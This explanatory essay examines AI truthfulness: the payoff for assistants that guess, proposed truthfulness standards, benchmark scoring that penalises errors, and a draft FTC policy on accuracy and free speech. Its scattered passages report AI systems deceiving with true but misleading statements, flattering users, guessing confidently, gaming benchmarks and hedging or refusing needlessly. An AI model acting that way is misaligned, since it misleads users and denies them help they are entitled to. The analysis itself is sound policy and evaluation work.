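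Of these requirements, confidence scores most directly address the choice between guessing and admitting doubt. They would warn users who cannot check an answer themselves. But a score of 95% on answers that are right 70% of the time would be worse than no score, so a rule that requires confidence scores must also require a test of their calibration.

Wachter and colleagues attribute the problem largely to incentives. They argue that companies that build models to maximise engagement and usability will treat factual content as secondary, and that safety measures designed to limit liability won't change that.

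### How a shared standard changes the payoffs

Imagine two companies that divide 100 million users between them and earn $10 a year from each user. If both assistants guess, or both admit uncertainty, each company gets half the users. If only one assistant guesses, its company attracts 60 million. The table shows what one of the companies earns in each case.

| | Rival admits uncertainty | Rival guesses |
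|---|---|---|
| Company admits uncertainty | $500 million | $400 million |
| Company guesses | $600 million | $500 million |

Guessing earns the company an extra $100 million whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both guess. Each then earns the same $500 million it would have earned if neither had guessed, but their users get worse answers.

A penalty that costs a guessing company more than $100 million a year on average would reverse this incentive. If assessors had an even chance of catching a company that guessed, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. Once both companies expect this penalty for guessing, both do better by admitting uncertainty, and neither loses users to the other.

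The standard's coverage matters as much as the size of the fine. If the standard applied to only one of the two companies, that company would earn $400 million while its rival earned $600 million, and the penalty for honesty that the standard was supposed to remove would remain. A national law that left out foreign assistants might have this effect.

The example also assumes that users who dislike "I don't know" would keep using one of the two assistants. If 10 million of them stopped when both assistants became more cautious, each company would earn $450 million, and both would have a reason to lobby against the standard even though it treated them equally.

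Binding rules can succeed where reputation fails, as liability did in the credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. But the experimenters could see at once whether a seller had supplied enough, while anyone enforcing a truthfulness standard would first have to find the errors.

### True statements that mislead

An assistant can deceive people without saying anything false. Suppose an assistant earns a commission on hotel bookings. A strict standard against false statements would forbid it from claiming that only one room is left when there are ten. But it could still say, truthfully, that forty people looked at the hotel that morning, without mentioning the building site next door.

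Critics of truthfulness standards fear that AI systems would replace forbidden tactics with subtler forms of deception. If training rewards a system for making sales, banning one tactic may lead it to use others more often. Certification could then make matters worse by leading users to lower their guard just as the deception became harder to spot, whereas obvious lies at least teach people to be careful.

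Evans and colleagues knowingly chose the narrow standard and offer a partial remedy. The standard also covers answers to follow-up questions, so a user could ask, "Have you left out anything that would change my mind?" The booking assistant would then have to mention the building site or state a falsehood. Such questions are probably most useful to professional testers, who can ask them thousands of times before a product's release. Ordinary users often won't think to ask, and a system that has detailed information about a user may be able to predict when that user won't.

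The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would cover the hotel example more directly, because their definition of careless speech includes answers that lack vital context. But every answer leaves something out, and people differ about what is vital. The building site may matter to a family with a baby but not to a guest who is out all day. An assessor would have to decide whose interests the answer should have served, which is much harder than checking how many rooms are left.

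Setting the fines is difficult too. If they depend only on how clearly false a statement was, a harmless slip may cost as much as a lie that brought in millions of dollars. A more obvious error may even draw a larger fine while misleading fewer people. Few would believe that the United States has three billion inhabitants, but many might accept 370 million. Fines based on harm would be more proportionate, but would bring back the problem of tracing damage.

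### Captured assessors

Political interests would have a reason to control an official body that decides what counts as true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda, and that even an honest body might make the mistakes of its time harder to correct. In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. An assessor relying on their views would have marked down an assistant for naming a bacterial infection, which later proved to be a main cause.

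Bias can also enter through small choices about how to read a claim. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complained that fact-checkers read a statement by Donald Trump about guns literally and called it false because of a few exceptions, but read a similar statement by Joe Biden about transmission loosely and called it an exaggeration. The contributor thought either reading could be defended, but that the fact-checkers should have used the same one for both men.

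Supporters reply that a standard need not settle every dispute. The rules that Evans and colleagues prefer would target egregious untruths and leave assistants free to differ on the rest. Many questions, such as whether a doctor is qualified in a certain field, have little to do with politics. Evans and colleagues also suggest several assessment bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. With more bodies, somebody is more likely to capture at least one, but a single group is less likely to control them all. Wachter and colleagues also insist that no entity, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth.

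These alternatives also have limits. Prediction markets work best when events soon show who was right, but events never settle many of the hardest disputes, such as what causes inequality between two groups. Wikipedia covers such disputes but attracts complaints of political bias.

Another reply is to make standards voluntary. People could choose whether to use a certified assistant and which certifier to trust, and a certifier that let politics distort its judgements could lose customers. But it might also attract people who share its politics, and each political camp could end up with an assistant certified to agree with it.

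A voluntary standard also loses much of the appeal of a shared one. In the example of the two companies, the rival could decline to join and keep guessing. Certification would then help the more honest company only if enough users looked for the certificate and understood it, which is the condition Zhang and colleagues identified for reliable models in general. A clear label might increase the number of users who do, because it would be easier to understand than a technical audit. A mandatory standard protects honest companies better but gives more power to whoever controls it. Some opponents think, on free speech grounds, that governments should not have this power at all.

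### Caveats and refusals

If a standard penalizes false answers but not failures to answer, a company's safest choice is an assistant that rarely answers. Suppose the company earns one cent per answer and expects to pay $1 in fines per wrong answer. It makes money only on answers with less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, the expected fine is five cents, so the company does better when the assistant refuses. Many users would have been glad to get that answer, especially with a warning that it might be wrong.

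The negligence test softens this incentive because it punishes a company only for failing to recognise or disclose a risk of error. An assistant that gave the answer and stated its 95% confidence could be wrong without being negligent. But the test also creates an incentive to hedge. Evans and colleagues note that expressing less confidence always makes an assistant less likely to violate the standard, and they worry about answers with too many caveats. If an assistant says "I'm not at all sure" before answers that are right 80% of the time, regular users will learn to ignore the phrase, and new users will distrust good advice.

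Excessive doubt can also mislead. When a system has obvious medical expertise but its answer expresses complete uncertainty about whether a treatment works, a reader may conclude that the evidence is unusually unclear. Refusals can leave gaps in public knowledge too. Wachter and colleagues warn that models' refusals to discuss genocide or historical violence against ethnic groups could help erase those events from history.

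Assessors could counter these incentives by measuring calibration in both directions, penalizing needless doubt as well as overconfidence. They could also publish how often each assistant declines to answer alongside how often it is wrong. Neither measure would require an official to rule on a disputed statement, and a testing laboratory could apply both without a new law.

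## The case for changing how the industry tests its models

Testing organisations already rank AI models, and companies quote the rankings when they launch a product. Kalai and colleagues think the tests behind these rankings are a large part of why models still guess. Their remedy is for the organisations to change how they mark their tests, which would not require a regulator.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student sitting an exam like that should never leave a blank, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average. Students also learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing, but developers keep judging language models by exam results, and use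 those results to choose training data, methods and the version to release.

### What the leading tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four widely followed leaderboards. The benchmarks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of fields. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

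The tenth benchmark, WildBench, may be worse, because it could score an honest "I don't know" lower than an invented answer. A language model marks replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. Other tests reward doubt, but they seldom feature in the headline rankings. In one, the model must say who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same lack of credit for doubt in four older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers also use GSM8K for training, where a reply without a number earns nothing, so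 its marking scheme directly shapes the model.

The journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16% right and 21% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 21% right and 77% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, so it had scored lower because it was more cautious about answering, not because it knew less.

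The example also counts a little against the argument, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway. Accuracy scores evidently don't stop a company from selling a more cautious model, even if they make the model look worse.

### Why new tests would not be enough

Researchers have already built tests for hallucination, but few leaderboards feature them. Kalai and colleagues explain that one extra test can stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests, but abstaining loses points on every test that counts only correct answers. A developer who improves one hallucination score by getting a model to abstain more may lower its scores on nine other tests, so Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties for errors to the tests that the industry already follows.

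They demonstrated the conflict with a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5. A team that judged models by accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions came with a stated penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 18 to 30. These scores don't account for the extra computation needed to produce and compare two answers, which was Xing's objection.

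### A scoring rule with a stated threshold

Under the proposed rule, each question states a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A model gains by answering when its expected score from doing so is more than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t turns this condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

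The table applies the rule to Systems A and B from the earlier example. A abstains on 30 of the 100 questions, while B guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty per error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 50% | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 75% | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 | −140 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, a slip that some press reports repeated. The formula gives 3, as does the journal version.)

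B's guesses are right 20% of the time, so B comes out ahead only when the threshold is below 20%.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exams use them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry. Test-makers would probably never agree on a single figure, but they don't have to if each question states its own. A good model can then do best at every level by answering freely when the penalty is low and abstaining more as it rises.

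No marking scheme can make a model know everything. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that every language model must fail on some questions, including whether certain computer programs will ever stop running. But the proof assumes the model must answer yes or no and cannot abstain.

### Benchmarks that now penalise errors

The most prominent test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. It covers law, health, business, software and other fields. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering a question raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0.

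Scores have risen quickly since then. The table uses three sets of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis: a spring edition of *AA-Omniscience*, a later edition, and the December figures in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score. The last column shows what each model would have scored with the same answers at a threshold of 75%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score at penalty 3 |
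|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 57% | 37% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (before October) | 67% | 24% | 43 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |

The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Still, at a threshold of 90% even Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29, lower than a system that never answered. That comparison is a little unfair, because the model might have abstained more if the questions had included such a threshold.

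The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also change which model scores higher. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* gives early figures for two models on this benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 43%, with hallucination rates of 88% and 58%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so Gemini was wrong on about 40% of the whole test and Claude on about 33%. With a penalty of 1, Gemini scores roughly 14 and Claude 10. With a penalty of 3, Gemini scores about −67 and Claude −56. The order changes at a penalty of about 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60%.

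Some other tests have moved in the same direction. Anthropic reported a net score of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a legal benchmark, and in Artificial Analysis' version of it, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. An empty page gets no credit either, so the rule doesn't reward a model for writing nothing, but it does give the model a reason to leave out a citation it can't support.

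### Whether the main rankings followed

Most readers look at one overall number. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 came first in Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index, even though it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently. On AA-Omniscience, it was the most accurate model that spring but ranked third by net score.

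The current version of the index combines nine tests, which Raschka lists in *AA Intelligence Index*. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. These weights favour caution within AA-Omniscience, where System A would earn 12 of the 15 available points (7 for accuracy and all 5 for avoiding hallucinations) and System B would earn 7.6. But AA-Omniscience is a small part of the index. Another 10% comes from a set of Humanity's Last Exam questions, on which a model gets credit only for matching the correct answer.

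The formula can also lower a model's score for answering correctly. Because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, a model with 79 right and 12 wrong out of 100 would lose a small fraction of a point if it replaced one of its abstentions with a correct answer. Test-makers who combine several measures need to check for such unintended effects.

Other tests can still penalize a missing answer as much as a wrong one. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions for safety reasons. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI counted those refusals as failures instead of passing the questions to an older Claude model. As a result, Fable 5's score on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. A model that said "I don't know" as often out of doubt would have scored no better.

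### Rankings by user vote

Some leaderboards have no marking scheme to reform. On Arena, the best known of these, a user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Companies follow the resulting ranking closely, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers it alongside conventional tests.

Suppose Systems A and B compete this way. Voters have no reason to prefer either system on the 70 questions that both answer identically. On the other 30, A says "I don't know" and B guesses, and we can assume voters prefer the guess unless they notice it is wrong. If they notice a quarter of B's 24 errors, B wins 24 of the 30 contests. A wins a majority only if they notice more than 15 of the 24 errors, or about 63%. Arena voters can take their time and look things up, but they aren't required to.

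A company can also build a model to appeal to the voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. That version reached second place, but Meta released a different one to the public.

But confident errors don't guarantee votes. GPT-5.5 trailed its competitors on subjective evaluations despite its confidence. The models differed in many other ways, so this one case is weak evidence of whether confidence helped or hurt.

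### Company promises and technical standards

Companies could also commit to candour without waiting for the test-makers. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic tells the model to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant, to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to tell white lies.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the ranking allows any score between them for no answer. With a score of 0.1, a model should guess whenever it is more than 10% sure, while with a score of 0.9 it should wait until it is more than 90% sure.

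Neither document sets an error rate to hold the company to, but outsiders can still compare its promises with test results. In December, when Claude Fable 5.2 failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time rather than, for example, declining to answer. This doesn't prove that the company broke a promise, because even a well-calibrated model will sometimes be wrong when it is fairly sure. To tell whether it did, a tester would need to know how confident the model sounded.

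The main technical standards don't supply the missing numbers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers a company's procedures, so a company could be certified even if its assistant guesses freely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation", its word for hallucination, among the risks in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, but the guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on standards to support the EU's AI Act, including its accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, but most everyday chatbot use falls outside that category.

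### Whether models follow the rule

Stating a threshold can improve models' behaviour only if they respond to it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models abstained more because they were offered the option, and they did not adjust for the threshold.

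The models barely took the threshold into account even when Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. This suggests the problem wasn't just that they didn't know their own chances of being right.

Larger models do better, but still not well. The four larger models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept giving wrong answers when the penalty for an error far exceeded the reward for a correct answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

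A developer could use separate software to decide which of the model's answers to show. The software would estimate the probability that an answer is right, correct that estimate using questions with known answers, and block any answer that falls below the threshold. Moon found that this worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon worked out the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the line at a threshold of 75%. A company would probably have to repeat the correction for each subject its users ask about.

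### How companies could game a better test

Developers can train a model on a benchmark's published questions, so that it gives memorised answers to questions it would otherwise get wrong. Artificial Analysis checks for this by comparing scores on its public questions with scores on questions it keeps private. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average difference was 0.2 points, which suggests that memorised answers had little effect.

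A company could also win on a single measure with a model that rarely answers. Before October, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few people would want as an adviser, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Its rate was 1%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to only 1% of the questions it failed to get right. The net score guards against this tactic, because a model that never answers gets 0.

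Stating the threshold creates a harder problem, because a model could learn to abstain when the instructions mention a penalty and keep guessing when they don't. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a high score under the new rule might reveal little about what users get. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping its rule secret from the products it tests and from their makers. The products look up documents before they answer, and the test subtracts 4 points per error, equivalent to a threshold of 80%. Secrecy lets the test measure how a product behaves as sold, but it brings back the dispute about who chooses the penalty. A sensible programme would probably use both kinds of test.

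Even a test nobody could game would remove only some of the pressure to guess. It would help most with developers who train for high scores and business customers who compare them. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash has probably never seen a leaderboard, so a company could come first in a reformed ranking, still lose users, and go back to building models that guess.

### Agreements between competitors

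The two companies in the earlier example could agree that their assistants will admit uncertainty instead of guessing, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree about their products. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The suit doesn't concern truthfulness, but subscribers might bring a similar complaint against an agreement to have assistants decline more questions, arguing that rivals had jointly decided to provide less for the same price.

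American courts often accept industry standards that benefit buyers, but they also look at who controlled the process of setting them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to exempt them from antitrust law.

A scoring rule from an independent tester carries less of this risk. Artificial Analysis didn't need the companies' agreement to start subtracting points for errors, and each company can still decide for itself how often its assistant abstains. The risk would grow if the companies chose the threshold together. For example, a threshold below 60% would have favored Google's Gemini 3 Pro over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and one above 60% would have favored Claude.

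## The case against government judging AI accuracy

A company can ignore a testing firm's scoring rule if it dislikes the rule, but it can't ignore a government agency that can take it to court. For that reason, some people who want AI to be accurate still don't want the state deciding which of its answers are. In the United States, they can appeal to the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

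Critics of government judgments about AI accuracy have had a specific document to object to since 1 July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In it, the FTC argued that AI companies may break the law by secretly steering their systems away from accurate answers.

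### How the FTC reasons

The draft originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed in December 2025. Trump wanted a single national policy on AI in place of differing state laws. He directed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the draft for comment (FTC, 2026).

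The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices.

The FTC's argument starts with advertising. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the draft cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its assistant Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from such language a promise that the systems try to produce the best answer they can within their technical limits. It adds that people rely on this promise, citing a figure that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking. It concludes that a company deceives users if it secretly trains its system to pursue some other aim. Its example is a developer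 that trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts, while still advertising the model as accurate.

The FTC's theory applies whatever the company's motive. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", including changes made under public pressure or to avoid liability. It could also cover a company that trained its assistant to flatter users so that they came back, and advertised it as accurate, because that company would be steering answers towards an aim its users didn't know about. But the FTC's examples are mainly about ideology, and it is hard to tell how interested it would be in such a case.

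### What the draft exempts

The draft does not cover wrong answers caused by technical or resource limits. For example, if a model gets a birthday wrong because the date never appeared in its training text, the company has not deceived anyone under this theory.

The exemption probably covers most hallucinations, but its boundary is unclear. Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess partly because developers train and select them using tests that reward guessing. When such a model invents a diagnosis for a rash, its lack of knowledge is a technical limit, but it guesses instead of expressing uncertainty partly because of the developer's choices. The FTC could treat the answer as an exempt hallucination or as the product of undisclosed steering towards higher test scores.

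The exemption also protects only the errors themselves, not what a company claims about them. In a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, the lawyer Bilal Sayyed notes that ordinary deception law applies to any specific, checkable claim a company can't support (Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*). If an assistant got 12% of questions wrong and its maker advertised an error rate of 1%, the FTC could bring a case over the advertisement even though none of the wrong answers was illegal.

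A company can pursue aims other than accuracy if it tells people. The FTC accepts that users already expect some balancing of accuracy against other aims. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A View from DC*, the agency mentions brevity, clarity and relevance, and adds that some users want deliberately inaccurate output, for instance as entertainment. If an aim would surprise users, the company has to disclose it clearly, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough. The bigger the surprise, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

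Finally, the FTC claims that Section 5 overrides any state law that would require a company to deceive its customers. The agency singles out a Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It fears that developers worried about liability for discrimination will distort accurate results without disclosing it.

Comments closed on 31 July, and on 31 August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal. A final version would tell companies how the FTC reads existing law, but it would not bind anyone by itself, and the FTC would still have to prove each violation.

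### Whether there is a neutral model to protect

Civil liberties groups such as the ACLU (2026) and EPIC (2026) commented on the proposal, as did free-market groups such as the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) and the R Street Institute (2026).

Three campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), made one of the most detailed objections. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue that the draft wrongly assumes every model has a truthful original state, which a developer then distorts. A model fresh from pretraining reproduces popular mistakes along with everything else, and post-training depends on developers' choices about which answers to reward. Neither stage produces a model that only states facts, so the FTC has no truthful original to tell a developer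 to restore.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the meaning of "accuracy" depends on the system. A program that looks for tumours in scans is accurate if its results match confirmed diagnoses. The word is harder to apply to a program that rates job applicants, and the groups think it makes no sense for a language model as a whole, much as nobody can say whether a search engine's ranking is accurate.

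That last claim goes too far if it means that nobody can measure a model's accuracy on factual questions, since Artificial Analysis does so on thousands of them. The objection is much stronger when people ask assistants for help with a marriage or a persuasive essay. Sayyed points out that such requests have many defensible answers, so the FTC has no best answer against which to measure a distortion. He would limit the theory to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to.

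Even where there are facts to check, altering a model's output can make it more accurate. The ACLU gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men for jobs more often than women because the men had searched for work more aggressively, although they were no better qualified. Correcting for this would have treated the sexes more equally and given employers a better guide to who could do the job. The FTC's draft presents equity as competing with accuracy. The two sometimes conflict, but a regulator would have to examine each system to find out whether they do.

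### The free speech objection

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that any accuracy standard must do this, since an official can't judge an answer's accuracy without examining what it says. They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. Few people would regard it as ordinary consumer protection if an agency announced that papers had promised readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim had to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

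The objection depends on the First Amendment covering AI answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and warned the government against trying to correct the balance of private speech. Critics of the FTC compare those choices with a developer's decisions about how to train a model, and add that users have their own right to receive the answers. Sayyed is more cautious, because the Court has not decided how the First Amendment applies to training or to AI output, and one justice raised AI as an open question.

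If AI answers do count as protected speech, they don't lose that protection just because they are false. ICLE cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which a man had lied at a public meeting about receiving the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime, and the leading opinion rejected any general exception for false statements. Fraud and defamation remain punishable, and advertising gets less protection than other speech.

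*Alvarez* is a bigger obstacle to the public truthfulness standards described earlier than it is to the FTC's draft, because the FTC ties its theory to what companies tell their customers. Under the standard that Evans and colleagues prefer, an assessor could penalize a careless false statement even if no one had advertised the system as accurate or been harmed. An American court might well see that as punishing falsehood for its own sake. This problem is partly specific to the United States. Wachter and colleagues wrote their proposal for Europe, where courts have accepted more interference with what companies say.

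The other worry is about who would judge accuracy, and it applies in any country. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects to the government installing itself as "the arbiter of truth". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that a later FTC with different politics could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science, vaccine safety or American history, and they say they would oppose that too.

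They also doubt the present government's record. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls this conclusion "not an evidence-based claim" on its public website. If an assistant gave the committee's answer, an official who relied on that website might judge it a distortion, even though the studies support it.

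Sayyed objects that the draft is one-sided. Its examples concern equity, historical injustice and "left-wing ideology". A footnote exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits, but doesn't explain why users would expect those and not the behavior in its examples. A user also doesn't get what she asked for when an assistant refuses to answer her question for an undisclosed safety reason. In another footnote, the FTC concedes that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

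A vague rule can also change behaviour without a court case, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win. Critics call this jawboning, meaning that officials use the threat of action to get what they couldn't lawfully order. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF contrast the FTC's inaction over Grok with Trump's treatment of Anthropic. The FTC took no action when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, or when it heaped praise on Elon Musk, who runs the company behind it. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. That dispute was also about the military's use of AI, so it is imperfect evidence of how the FTC would behave.

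### Speech and conduct

The ACLU shares these concerns about expression but wants governments to regulate much of what AI does. It distinguishes a model that writes an essay, which produces speech, from one that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Discrimination in those decisions is conduct, and states can forbid it whether a person or a program makes the decision. The ACLU therefore rejects the FTC's suggestion that anti-discrimination laws restrict truthful speech. It adds that people may reasonably expect an AI product to obey such laws, in which case a company that follows them is doing what people expect.

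Government already judges the accuracy of some automated output. The ACLU mentions the FTC's case against RealPage, whose tenant-screening software wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records. The FTC brought the case under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which courts have repeatedly upheld against free speech challenges. Whether a named person has a criminal record is a narrow question that an official can check against public records. Officials would find it much harder to check a chatbot's answers to everything it might be asked.

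### How the FTC could answer

The FTC can reply that its theory doesn't require it to decide what is true. Suppose a company advertises an assistant as having no political tilt, but instructs its trainers in an internal memo to give higher marks to answers that favour one party. An investigator can compare the memo with the advertisement without deciding which party is right. Users have almost no chance of discovering the memo themselves. The company could keep the tilt if it told users about it.

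The FTC already expects influencers to disclose that a company is paying them, and it doesn't need to judge whether the product they promote is any good. The critics Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that deception law may also apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what AI companies have promised. Sayyed thinks slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. Under the FTC's own policy, an implied promise that isn't clear from the advertisement itself requires outside evidence, such as surveys, that people understood it that way. The 90% figure shows that users rely on answers, but not what they believe about how developers train the models. Sayyed adds that the FTC's main evidence of companies secretly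 training models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies before it finalises anything.

ICLE points to the companies' warnings. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google and xAI have similar language in their terms or notices. This argument is weaker than it looks, because users who are warned that an assistant makes mistakes aren't told that its developer pushed the mistakes in a particular direction. The lack of evidence about what users expect is a more serious problem for the FTC, though research could fix it.

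Disclosure is also more complicated for AI than for influencers. Whether an influencer was paid is a matter of fact, but people often disagree about whether a developer has put "ideology" ahead of accuracy. American law generally lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A company that believes its training makes answers fairer and more accurate would object to announcing that it had sacrificed accuracy to ideology, and a court might agree.

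The FTC could avoid some of these problems by adopting Sayyed's neutral version of its rule. It would then act only where it had evidence that users held a specific expectation and that a company had departed from it in a way that mattered to them. The company's aim would be irrelevant, so the rule would apply equally to secret steering towards engagement and secret steering towards equity.

### Why the claim over state laws is weak

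The FTC's claim to override state laws has less support than the rest of the draft. A company deceives users when what it says differs from what it does, so it can avoid deception by disclosing what it does. It could adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law, tell its users so, and satisfy the FTC as well. As Sayyed observes, the FTC's own account of disclosure undermines its claim that the two conflict.

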